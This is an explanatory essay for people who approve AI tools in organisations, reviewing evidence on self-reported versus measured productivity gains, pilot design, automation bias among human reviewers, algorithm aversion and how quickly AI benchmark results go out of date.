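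Selection bias undermined the second trial, and it could undermine any pilot. Some developers refused to join because they would have to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made people choosier.

Suppose AI halves the time for 40 out of 100 equally long tasks and makes no difference to the other 60, which saves 20% of the total time. If staff keep 20 of those 40 tasks out of the pilot, it will measure a saving of only 12.5%.

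METR has since tried giving everyone the same task, which prevents people from choosing what to submit. *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people had eight hours to speed up a program that gives an AI model extra training. Those randomly assigned to Claude Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Claude Opus 4.6 achieved in eight. The pilot compared two AI models on one task, so it does not show how much time either saves over working without AI.

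Surveys cost much less to run, but they give much more favorable results. When METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April, the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, while median estimates of the increase in their work's value were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because a researcher might, for example, build in an hour a chart that would once have taken a day, but that nobody needed. METR also examined the seven people with the most extreme claims, who had reported at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public results from two of them, and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

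### The British government's 26 minutes a day

From the end of September to December 2024, twelve British government organisations gave 20,000 employees Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software. The Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025) reports an average saving of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days a year. Because the trial involved real staff, this is the kind of evidence that approvers receive.

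The Government Digital Service says plainly that the 26-minute daily saving is self-reported, and nobody timed it. Towards the end of the trial, 7,115 users estimated how much time they saved each day by choosing a range, from less than 5 minutes to more than an hour. Analysts then averaged the midpoints of these ranges, counting the top range as 60 minutes.

The respondents made up 36% of licence holders and were probably more enthusiastic than the rest. Only 2% of them had not used Copilot at all, whereas usage records show that about 20% of licence holders had not used it in the previous 30 days. If everyone who didn't respond saved nothing, the average saving falls to about 9 minutes.

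The Department for Business and Trade, one of the twelve organisations, published its own evaluation. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) covers 1,000 licences and draws on 300 diaries in which staff recorded how they used Copilot. Of the staff who returned diaries, 72% were satisfied and fewer than 1% were dissatisfied. The department found small time savings on most kinds of task, but no evidence that they had made staff more productive. Colleagues without Copilot hadn't noticed any improvement either.

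The department's evaluators counted time more strictly than the cross-government survey did. They counted time as a loss if someone did not use what Copilot produced, or did a task only because they had Copilot. For example, ten minutes spent generating a picture that a presentation didn't need counted as minus ten minutes.

Usage records are another reason to doubt the reported saving of 26 minutes a day. The department's licence holders averaged 72 Copilot actions over 63 working days, or just over one a day. At that rate, each action would have to save about 23 minutes. Survey respondents may have used Copilot more than the average, but a typical licence holder in the department probably saved much less than 26 minutes a day.

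None of this proves that Copilot failed to raise productivity. Only six colleagues without Copilot gave their views. The department also watched people do set tasks, six with Copilot and five without, and had an analyst grade the results blind. The method is good, but eleven people are far too few to detect a modest gain. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that the quality and accuracy of the output varied a lot between tasks. The trial also took place two years ago, and the product may have changed since.

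Adding a comparison group does not help much if its members already differ from the users. In another British evaluation, at the Department for Work and Pensions, Copilot users scored 0.56 points higher than non-users on a seven-point scale of job satisfaction. But Technology Record's *UK government trial finds Microsoft 365 Copilot boosts job satisfaction* notes that the department did not allocate licences at random and had no measurements from before the trial. The users may have been more satisfied with their jobs before they started using Copilot.

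### When experience makes the estimate worse

*The efficiency-gain illusion* (Yu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) used much simpler tasks, such as adding numbers, finding a spelling mistake or writing a short thank-you message. The participants were American adults recruited online, and the AI was GPT-4o. One sample predicted how long the tasks would take, and another did them while a hidden timer ran.

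| | Predicted | Measured |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 99.0 seconds | 93.7 seconds |
| With AI | 43.3 seconds | 86.2 seconds |
| Time saved | 55.7 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their times without AI well, but the tasks took twice as long with AI as they had expected. The measured time saving from AI was too small to distinguish from zero. On the easier versions, people using AI were 10 seconds slower, partly because they had to type or paste in a request.

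Another experiment, with 592 people, tested whether practice helps. People who had to do two tasks with AI then chose it for 44.5% of the next tasks, compared with 27.7% for people who had first worked alone. The group that had used AI was also less likely to agree that working alone was faster, although people who chose AI took about 7 seconds longer on average.

All these tasks took less than five minutes, so the figures don't apply to long reports or programming. They are more relevant to a pilot in which staff mostly use AI for short emails. The second experiment measured people's choices only minutes after their first tasks, so it can't show whether the mistaken belief lasts.

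Users can misjudge accuracy as well as speed. In *AI Makes You Smarter but None the Wiser*, people who attempted 20 logic problems with AI estimated that they got about 17 right, but they got about 13. These people were not approvers, but an approver who asked such users how accurate their work was would hear about 85%, when the actual figure was about 65%.

### When feedback does teach people

These studies suggest that people learn from experience about things they can observe. Programmers see how long each task takes, so they become fairly good at predicting it. But they don't see how long the same task would have taken without AI, so they may not learn how much time it saves even after years of use.

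Users can learn a system's accuracy more easily, provided they find out which answers were wrong. In Yin, Vaughan and Wallach's speed-dating experiment, the stated accuracy mattered less once volunteers had seen how often the model was right. But novices may not recognise errors, as Nourani and colleagues suggested about their insect-identification experiment. A clerk who knows the school bus timetable will quickly learn whether an AI gets it right, but may not learn whether its answers on immigration law are correct.

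For a trial to correct a first impression, the cases and the system also have to stay similar. Ventura and colleagues found that the cases people saw affected their trust more than the introduction did, so staff who pilot a system in a quiet month may misjudge how far to trust it in a busy one. In a study by Erlei and colleagues, volunteers faced a new set of systems after every decision and learned little from feedback about how many were bad. If a vendor replaces the underlying model during a pilot, what staff learned before the change may no longer apply.

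Even with perfect feedback, one person rarely sees enough cases to tell a good system from a very good one. But if 50 people each record the results of 30 cases, the organisation has 1,500 cases, and can expect about 75 errors from a system that is right 95% of the time and about 150 from one that is right 90%. Asking the 50 people only for their impressions loses most of that information.

### Designing an informative pilot

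Before the hypothetical district office pilots AI for drafting replies to parents, the superintendent should write down how many minutes per email the system will save, what share of replies will be good enough to send, and what results would lead the district to reject it. Otherwise, it is easy to decide afterwards that the results were roughly what everyone expected. Over several purchases, comparing the written predictions with the results will also show whether the superintendent tends to be too hopeful after demonstrations.

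Staff may be able to predict which tasks AI will speed up, even when they misjudge by how much. TFD (2026) reanalysed METR's second trial in *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* and estimated a 12% speed-up on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially, compared with 6% overall. This is one blogger's analysis of data that METR itself considers unreliable.

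The office then needs a comparison group. It could take 400 emails as they arrive and have a computer randomly pick 200 for the clerks to answer with AI. Every clerk would answer some emails with AI and some without, so differences between clerks would largely cancel out. The clerks should not choose which emails to include, for the reason METR discovered. The office should also count every email in the group the computer assigned it to, even if the clerk ignored the AI's draft and started again, because the time lost is part of using the system.

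The clerks record the time they spend on each email, including corrections. Someone who knows the work then grades all 400 replies without being told which involved AI, using the standard the office would apply to an employee, as Hong did at Epoch AI. If the AI has a recognisable style, the grader may still be able to tell. If the district might later send replies unread, the grader also needs to mark the AI's original drafts, because the finished replies include the clerks' corrections.

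If replies take 10 minutes on average, with a standard deviation (a measure of how much they vary) of 6 minutes, 200 emails in each group give a margin of error of about 1.2 minutes on the time saved, which is small enough to detect a saving of 2 minutes. Changes in quality are harder to detect. If about 90% of replies in each group are acceptable, the margin on the difference is about 6 percentage points, so a fall to 80% would probably show up in the pilot, but a fall to 87% could easily go unnoticed.

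The office should still survey the clerks, who know which parts of the software are awkward and whether they would keep using it. A survey can also reveal benefits to particular groups that don't show up in an average. At the Department for Business and Trade, for example, neurodiverse staff were more likely than others to recommend Copilot. But the clerks' estimates of accuracy and time saved should not replace the measurements.

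A pilot like this isn't always worth the 20 hours it takes to grade 400 replies at three minutes each. A short survey may be enough if the tool is cheap, a clerk checks every reply, and the district can cancel next month. A district that plans to send 200,000 replies a year without anyone reading them should run the pilot.

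## Automation bias and the promise that a human will catch the errors

A school district that has a clerk check every AI-written reply seems to need much less evidence about the system than one that sends replies unread. Many approvals depend on this argument:

1. The system sometimes makes mistakes.
2. A person reviews every output before it takes effect.
3. The reviewer will notice the mistakes.

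If people will review an AI system's output and catch its errors, the system looks safe to approve even when nobody knows its exact error rate. An organisation can insist on review, but staff can satisfy a "human in the loop" rule by countersigning recommendations they haven't examined, as Sánchez (2026) points out in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis. It is much harder to guarantee that reviewers will notice mistakes. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, warns that people are not always effective and consistent reviewers of AI output.

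The experiments on this question tested doctors and online workers, not approvers. This matters less here than elsewhere because the approver's argument is about what reviewers do.

### Automation bias and its relatives

The idea of automation bias comes from aviation research. People who follow an automated output despite evidence against it can make two kinds of error. In an *error of commission*, they act on a wrong output, like a pilot who shuts down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning. In an *error of omission*, they overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, like a pilot who misses a fuel leak because no alarm sounded. A clerk could make the first error by approving a reply with the wrong term dates, and the second by leaving an email about a child's safety until Monday because the software hadn't marked it urgent.

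*Complacency* is checking too little because the system usually works. A complacent clerk doesn't open the bus timetable, while a clerk with automation bias may open it, see a different time and still send the AI's answer. Most experiments record only the final answer, so researchers can't tell the two apart.

*Anchoring* is the tendency to stay close to the first number or answer one sees, whatever its source. Researchers often measure how far advice moves an estimate with the *weight of advice*, which is (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate). If a doctor first estimates 20%, sees an AI estimate of 40% and settles on 30%, the weight is 0.5. Ignoring the advice gives 0 and adopting it completely gives 1.

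Following an aid that is usually right can also be reasonable. Suppose an AI decides which pupils qualify for a free bus pass and is right 95% of the time, while a clerk working from memory is right 80% of the time. If their errors are independent, they will disagree about 23% of pupils, and the AI will be right in 83% of those disagreements. Deferring to the AI is then sensible, even though the clerk will pass on some of its errors. If the clerk looks up the rules and is then right 99% of the time, the AI will be right in only 16% of disagreements, and deferring to it would be automation bias.

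The distinction matters for judging the clerk. It matters less to the approver, because a wrong decision gets through in either case.

### Wrong and missing suggestions on mammograms

In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what they believed was an AI system. For each mammogram, the system suggested a category on the BI-RADS scale, which radiologists use to describe breast images and doctors use to help decide what to do next. The system was simulated, so the researchers controlled its mistakes. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build up the system's credibility, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong.

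| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced (11) | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced (11) | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced (5) | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists, who averaged more than 15 years in the field, chose the wrong category for more than half of the mammograms with wrong AI suggestions, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023).

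The drop seems larger than the harm the wrong suggestions did, because nobody read the mammograms without suggestions and the gap between the columns also includes any help from right ones. Every radiologist also saw the ten correct suggestions first, so the experiment can't show whether that run made them more trusting. Sánchez adds that 12 errors in 40 is far above the error rate of systems in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the readings. The study is good evidence that radiologists can be swayed, but not of how often it happens in a clinic.

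A later study tested errors of omission and did compare readings with and without AI. Ten readers from Britain's National Health Service interpreted 60 screening examinations both ways while the researchers tracked their eyes. On cancers that the AI had missed, the readers' median detection rate fell from 71% without AI to 39% with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers also looked at these cases less often and for less time when using AI, which suggests complacency. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many cases that the AI got wrong.

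Even if reviewers make some errors like these, they can still do better with AI than without it, as radiologists did in the Swedish screening trial.

### Doctors who had taken a course on AI

A hospital might hope to solve the problem by training its staff. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) studied 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Half the doctors got the original recommendations, and the other half got a version in which the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six.

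Doctors scored 84.9% on diagnostic reasoning with the original recommendations and 73.3% with the flawed set. Medical colleagues graded them without knowing which group they were in. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted ChatGPT.

The doctors' preferred diagnosis was correct 90.5% of the time in the group with the original recommendations and 76.1% of the time in the group with three flawed ones. These averages include the three cases with sound advice. If the whole difference came from the flawed cases, doctors in the second group still got about 62% of those right. Everyone had taken the course, so training didn't prevent the problem, but the trial had no untrained group for comparison and can't show whether training reduced it.

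Zwaan and colleagues replied that the result shows the effect of wrong information from any source. A doctor who reads a wrong diagnosis in a referral letter may be misled too. Both groups in the trial got their advice from ChatGPT, so the trial compared good advice with bad and can't show whether the doctors trusted the bad advice because it came from a machine.

A trial could settle this by giving another group of doctors the same wrong recommendations but attributing them to an experienced colleague. If these doctors followed the recommendations less often than doctors who were told they came from ChatGPT, that would be evidence of automation bias. Including a group that received no advice would let researchers separately measure the harm from wrong recommendations and the benefit from right ones.

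Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether the supposed source of advice changes how doctors use it. They gave 138 radiologists and 127 doctors in internal or emergency medicine eight chest X-ray cases each, with wrong advice on two. Human experts had written all the advice, but half the doctors believed it came from an AI and half from an experienced radiologist. Wrong advice made both kinds of doctor much less accurate. Its supposed source made no detectable difference to accuracy, even though radiologists rated the advice as poorer when they thought an AI had produced it.

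This supports Zwaan and colleagues' reply, at least for short pieces of advice about X-rays. A chatbot that argues fluently for its diagnosis might be more persuasive, but Gaube and colleagues did not test one.

The dispute matters more for choosing remedies than for the approver's argument. If it makes no difference whether advice comes from an AI or a person, a hospital can't solve the problem by hiding that an AI wrote the draft, and it should expect similar trouble when doctors review a trainee's drafts. The choice of reviewer may matter more. In the X-ray experiment, 28% of radiologists rejected both pieces of wrong advice and 28% got both cases wrong. Among the other doctors, 17% rejected both and 42% got both cases wrong.

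Warnings about particular outputs may also help. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (2026) reports a trial in which 72 AI-trained doctors saw recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1, again with errors in three of six cases. Some doctors also saw ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by three other language models. They scored 7.6 points higher than doctors who saw only the recommendations, though the true benefit could plausibly be from 1.4 to 13.9 points. The trial tested the two warnings together, so it can't show which one helped.

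### Weaker effects among experts

In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) found much less automation bias among 28 pathology specialists. The specialists estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with a working AI model. The model was highly accurate on about half the images. Rosbach and colleagues counted automation bias only when a specialist first placed an image on the correct side of 25%, a threshold for one kind of genetic test, and then switched to the wrong side, agreeing with the AI.

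This happened in 38 of 560 assessments, or about 7%. An earlier review had found rates of 6% to 11% in other medical specialties. In another 29, the specialists switched from wrong to right with the AI's help, and their estimates were closer to the truth overall when they used it.

The 7% is a share of all 560 assessments, including those in which the AI was right or the specialist had been wrong from the start, so it doesn't mean that specialists caught 93% of the AI's errors. If only 100 assessments paired a wrong AI with a specialist who had been right alone, 38 switches would mean that specialists gave in 38% of the time. The paper doesn't report how many such assessments there were. But some of the 38 switches might have happened without the AI, because people's estimates of the same image vary from day to day and nobody repeated the task without AI.

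Half of the assessments had a ten-second countdown. There were 19 harmful switches with the countdown and 19 without it, but the final estimates in those cases were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19 percentage points without it. Specialists moved further towards the AI's estimates when they had to hurry, and those with more experience moved less.

Experience mattered even more in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, in which nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. When the AI marked a harmless blood vessel as a possible aneurysm, a dangerous bulge in an artery, inexperienced readers rated only 23% of cases as unremarkable, compared with 63% of the same cases without AI. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both with and without AI. Each percentage comes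 from only 30 readings, so the study could easily have missed a modest effect on the experts.

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for automation bias in ordinary clinical work at two Chinese hospitals. Their trial, reported in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, covered 2,069 patients and 111 specialists. A chatbot interviewed patients before their appointments and sent specialists a report with suggested diagnoses. To check whether specialists were copying from the reports, the researchers tested whether a classifier could tell notes on patients who had used the chatbot from notes on patients who hadn't. Its performance was consistent with chance (F1 of 0.57, P = 0.81).

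Tao and colleagues call this compelling evidence that the specialists were not simply adopting the chatbot's output. But nobody planted errors in the reports, so the trial doesn't show whether a specialist would have noticed one. The chatbot's diagnoses also matched the specialists' in about two-thirds of cases, and a match doesn't show whether the specialist copied the diagnosis or reached it independently. The specialists spent an average of 15 seconds reading each report. They then met the patient for about three minutes, which gave them separate evidence that a clerk checking a written draft may not have.

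These results fit a wider pattern in Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*. Nine of the studies they discuss found automation bias and four did not, and the effect was much weaker when experts did realistic tasks. They note that crowd workers had little incentive to check the AI's answers. An approver whose reviewers are experts therefore has some reason to expect less automation bias, although the radiologists in Dratsch and colleagues' experiment were experts and still showed it.

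### What makes a reviewer reject a suggestion

An organisation can't always choose expert reviewers, but it does decide how much effort reviewers need to reject an output. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of that effort with 2,784 online workers. The workers checked greenhouse gas figures that an AI had supposedly copied from tables in company reports, though the researchers had prepared the figures. The first three were either all right or all wrong, and four of the remaining seven were wrong.

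Half the workers had to type the correct figure whenever they rejected a suggestion, while the others only had to mark it as wrong. Those who had to supply a correction rejected fewer suggestions and let more errors through. They also wrongly rejected fewer correct figures, so their overall accuracy was no worse. But one kind of mistake may do much more harm than the other. If a clerk can accept a draft with one click but must spend ten minutes rewriting a rejected one, the district should expect more wrong replies to go out.

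The accuracy of the first three suggestions made no meaningful difference to how people handled the rest. This is evidence against the idea that early successes make reviewers too trusting, though three suggestions may be too few to build trust. Dratsch and colleagues used ten to try to do so. A 75 pence bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers made no difference either. Beck and colleagues suggest that people may already have been doing their best, or that the bonus was too small.

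Attitudes mattered more. People who viewed AI and automation more favourably missed more errors, while sceptics were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct suggestions. Fewer than half of the workers completed the attitude survey, and the researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their accuracy. Still, a manager who asks the office's keenest AI users to check AI output may be picking the wrong people.

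The kind of error made the largest difference to how often workers caught it. They caught 82% of mistyped figures and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of figures that broke the rules for what to count. Nobody did the task without AI suggestions, so the 31% rate may reflect confusion about the rules more than deference to AI. Telling reviewers to be more sceptical would not help much with errors they don't understand.

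### How many errors survive review

If a system handles N items and gets a share e of them wrong, and reviewers catch a share c of the errors, then N × e × (1 − c) errors remain. Suppose the hypothetical district sends 200,000 replies a year with a system whose drafts are right 90% of the time. Its clerks will see 20,000 wrong drafts a year, and the number that reach parents depends on how many the clerks catch.

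The district's earlier calculation, in which a good draft saved 5 minutes and a bad one wasted 5, assumed that clerks catch every error. When a clerk reads a bad draft and misses the error, the loss is 195 minutes, which is the 5 minutes spent reading plus the 190 minutes lost by sending a wrong reply without reading it.

| Share of errors caught | Example of a similar result | Wrong replies sent per year | Minutes gained or lost per 100 emails |
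|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | Inexperienced radiologists | 16,000 | −1,120 |
| 31% | Online workers, broken rules | 13,800 | −911 |
| 46% | Very experienced radiologists | 10,800 | −626 |
| 82% | Online workers, mistyped figures | 3,600 | +58 |
| 95% | None (assumed) | 1,000 | +305 |
| 100% | None (earlier assumption) | 0 | +400 |

The examples come from very different tasks, so they don't predict what a school clerk would catch. Correcting a mammogram's category is also harder than noticing that something is wrong with it. But the table shows how much the approver's argument depends on the share of errors that clerks catch, which few approvers know. The district breaks even only if clerks catch about 79% of errors. If they catch fewer than about 26%, reading the replies costs more than it saves, and the district would lose less by sending them unread, though it should not do that with this system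 either.

A better system can reduce errors more than better reviewers can. If the system is right 99% of the time, clerks will see 2,000 wrong drafts a year. They may check less carefully when errors are rare, but even if they catch only 20% of them, only 1,600 wrong replies will go out. That is fewer than half of the 3,600 that would go out if the system were right 90% of the time and clerks caught 82% of its errors.

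Adding a second clerk helps less than it seems to, because both tend to miss the same kinds of error. Suppose half of the errors are slips that each clerk catches 82% of the time, and half are misapplied rules that each catches 31% of the time. One clerk misses 43.5% of all errors. Most of those are misapplied rules, which the second clerk is also likely to miss, so about 25% of all errors remain after both checks. Only 19% would remain if the second clerk missed 43.5% of the errors the first one left.

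An approver can measure the catch rate by having someone plant known errors in the drafts and remove any the clerks miss before the replies go out. The errors should include serious ones that are hard to spot, since users in Mittal and colleagues' study rated the most severe failures as the hardest to notice. The district needs a catch rate of 79% to break even. If clerks catch 80 of 100 planted errors, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 71% to 87%, so the approver couldn't tell whether the district would break even. If they catch 90, the range is about 83% to 94%, which is above the break-even rate.

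The person who marks the results also needs an answer key prepared without the AI's help. *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation* (2026) explains that when the answer key has the same omissions as the AI's answers, the scoring penalises reviewers who were right to doubt the AI and hides the over-reliance of those who trusted it.

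## When approvers underestimate AI

A clerk who throws away every AI draft will never pass on an AI mistake, but the district has paid for a tool that saves no time. An approver makes the same error on a larger scale by rejecting a system that would have done the job well. The approver may do this because they saw the system make a mistake, because people gave its good advice too little weight, or because the evidence against it was out of date.

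### Rejecting a system after seeing it err

The best-known evidence on algorithm aversion comes from *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), which reports five experiments with 2,367 people. The participants were online workers or visitors to a university laboratory, not approvers. In the first experiment, 361 people played business school admissions officers. They read the files of real past applicants and predicted each one's eventual percentile rank in the class.

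Some participants made 15 practice predictions and saw how far off they were. Others saw a statistical model's predictions, both their own and the model's, or neither. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own predictions or the model's on ten more applicants, at $1 for each prediction within 5 percentiles of the truth.

The model did better than people in all five experiments. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's in predictions about the students, and 90% to 97% larger in ranking American states by number of airline passengers. Of the 741 people who saw both sets of predictions, 83% saw the model do better. Yet people who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it than people who hadn't, in all four experiments that tested this. In three of the four, this was clearly true even of those who had seen the model beat the human.

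Seeing the model's results lowered participants' confidence in it from about 3.1 to 2.6 on a five-point scale, while seeing their own results made no clear difference to their confidence in themselves. Some loss of confidence in the model was reasonable, because its predictions for the students were off by about 23 percentiles on average, and guessing 50 for every student would be off by 25 if the students were spread evenly. But the participants' own predictions were worse, off by about 27.

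In the largest experiment, seeing the model's results made people's estimates more accurate but their choices worse. People who hadn't seen the results expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and expected to get 17 right themselves. The model actually got about 6 right, and people got about 2. People who had seen the results expected the model to get only about 15. But among people who expected the model to get more states exactly right than they would, 55% of those who had seen its results chose it, compared with 63% of those who hadn't.

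An approver can avoid this mistake by comparing the system with the staff who do the work now. A hospital that finds five errors in 100 AI-written notes should count the errors in 100 doctor-written notes too. It should also check the kinds of errors, since parents turned against a chatbot more sharply when it made mistakes a person wouldn't.

Researchers have tried other remedies. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people use an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe (2025), in *Interaction Context is Key*, reviewed experiments on reducing aversion. The approaches they consider most promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task in more objective terms. A vendor could use both of these approaches to sell a bad product,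 so the approaches may raise acceptance without improving anyone's judgment.

### Preferring an algorithm's advice but using too little of it

People who haven't seen an algorithm make mistakes often prefer it to a person. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, gave volunteers identical advice but told some it came from an algorithm and others it came from people. They measured how much weight volunteers gave the advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted completely).

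| What volunteers estimated | Number of volunteers | Weight if "from an algorithm" | Weight if "from people" |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person's weight, from a photograph | 202 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Songs' positions in the charts | 215 | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much one stranger would like another | 286 | 0.38 | 0.26 |

Logg and colleagues asked 119 researchers to predict the result in the last row, and the researchers expected volunteers to give more weight to human advice. Algorithm aversion had become so well known that the researchers expected it even though the volunteers didn't show it.

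Another of these experiments used the airline task from Dietvorst and colleagues. Before seeing any results, 88% of volunteers chose the algorithm's estimate over another participant's, and 66% chose it over their own. These findings are compatible with those of Dietvorst and colleagues, who found aversion to the algorithm after people had watched it err. An approver might be too keen on an AI system after a flawless demonstration and too harsh on it after one bad answer in a trial.

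People can also favour an algorithm's advice over another person's and still use it too little. In a further experiment with 671 people, the algorithm's advice drew on the estimates of 314 others. The average of so many guesses is usually much better than any one person's, so Logg and colleagues put the best weight at 1, which means adopting the advice completely. Volunteers gave the algorithm's advice a weight of 0.34. They gave one other person's advice 0.24, when the best weight was about 0.5.

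Logg and colleagues compared 70 people who worked in American national security with 301 online workers. The professionals gave less weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the online workers'. The accuracy comparison covers only three events, and the advice on one of them was badly wrong. The evidence that the professionals gave advice less weight is stronger, and this tendency may be a problem for approvers who are experts in their own field.

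*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), by Jackson Lu of MIT and seven co-authors, combined 163 studies. According to MIT's summary, *How we really judge AI* (2025), people prefer AI only if they think it is more capable than a person and the task does not depend on someone's individual circumstances. For example, they tend to favour AI for detecting fraud and resist it for therapy, job interviews and medical diagnosis.

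People who prefer a human to an AI don't always underestimate the AI. Someone may know exactly how accurate a diagnostic system is and still want to talk to a doctor. But the review suggests that a hospital could have more trouble getting staff and patients to accept a diagnostic tool than an equally accurate fraud detector.

### Why accurate predictions did not help radiologists

Even professionals who think an AI system is accurate can fail to benefit from it. In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026, first released in 2023), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues had 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with and without an AI's estimate of the probability of each condition. Sometimes the radiologists also saw the patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have. Most of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers measured accuracy against the combined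 opinion of five experienced chest specialists.

The AI alone had an AUROC of 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. Optimally combining its estimates with a radiologist's would have produced 0.88. When the radiologists saw the AI's estimates, they adjusted their own towards them but did not become more accurate on average. But clinical history reduced their average error by 4%. Distrust doesn't seem to explain why the AI didn't help, since only 16% of the radiologists thought it was inaccurate.

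Agarwal and colleagues attribute the result to two mistakes in how the radiologists combined the evidence. One was giving the AI too little weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks a patient has a 20% chance of a condition, or odds of 1 to 4. The AI then provides new evidence that is 16 times as likely if the patient has the condition as if they don't. Multiplying the odds by 16 gives 16 to 4, so the radiologist should now think the chance is 80%.

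The researchers estimated that radiologists gave the AI's evidence a weight of 0.26 and their own a weight of 0.88, where 1 is correct. The weights are exponents. If a radiologist's own evidence gives odds of 1 to 4 and the AI's evidence should multiply those odds by 16, the radiologist would end up with odds of (1/4)^0.88 × 16^0.26, or about 0.6 to 1, which is only a 38% chance.

The harm came from radiologists treating the AI's estimate as independent evidence when both estimates were based on the same X-ray. Underweighting the AI's estimate would not have cancelled the whole benefit, because a radiologist who adjusts too little in the right direction still gets closer to the truth.

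Suppose a condition affects 10% of patients, and the radiologist and the AI both put one patient's chance at 30% because of the same faint shadow. The AI's estimate adds no new information, so the radiologist's should stay at 30%. But a radiologist who treats the AI's estimate as independent will count it as further evidence of disease, because 30% is well above the 10% average. With the weights above, the radiologist's estimate rises to about 40%.

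In the experiment, the AI's estimates helped radiologists when the AI was confident that a condition was absent and made them less accurate when it was unsure, and the two effects roughly cancelled out. This is compatible with Dratsch and colleagues' finding that wrong suggestions often misled radiologists, because even a wrong suggestion that is given little weight can change a close decision.

A hospital that piloted this AI with its radiologists would probably find no gain and might conclude that the AI was inaccurate. The pilot would correctly measure the value of using the AI in this way, but not the AI's accuracy. To measure accuracy, the hospital would also have to score the AI's predictions separately from the radiologists' readings.

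Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the evidence correctly, most cases should go either to the AI alone or to a radiologist without it. That would be a big change to base on one image-reading system and a standard that rests on expert opinion. The Swedish screening trial suggests a milder approach, in which AI helps decide how many radiologists read each image, but at least one always does.

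### How fast test results go out of date

Participants in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments thought people were better than the model at learning from mistakes. That was a fair view of a fixed formula, but AI companies now release better models every few months. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported the launch of Claude Fable 5 on 9 June. On 1 September, Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reported the launch of Fable 5.1, which Anthropic said was better at programming and multi-step office work, at the same base price. Fable 5.2 followed in November. A hospital that began a 90-day pilot of Fable 5 on its launch day would have finished about a week after Fable 5.1 came out.

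Two difficult tests show how much can change in a year or two.

| Test | Earlier best score | Later score |
|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 2.5% (October 2025) | 41.3%, Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 8% on the full set (early 2025) | 74.2% with tools, Claude Fable 5.2 (November 2026) |

The later scores come from Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of 240 projects, most of them paid work that freelancers had already done, in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Half took a professional more than 11.5 hours. Human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. The researchers keep 230 projects private, so leaked answers probably don't explain the rise.

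The test conditions differed, however. The Remote Labor Index lets testers choose the software an agent runs in, and Anthropic ran Fable 5.2 at a high effort setting, so the rise may reflect better tools and more computing as well as a better model. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic fields, the 8% came from a model without tools, so some of the increase to 74.2% comes from adding them. That matters to a researcher measuring how much the models themselves improved, but less to a buyer whose product will include the tools.

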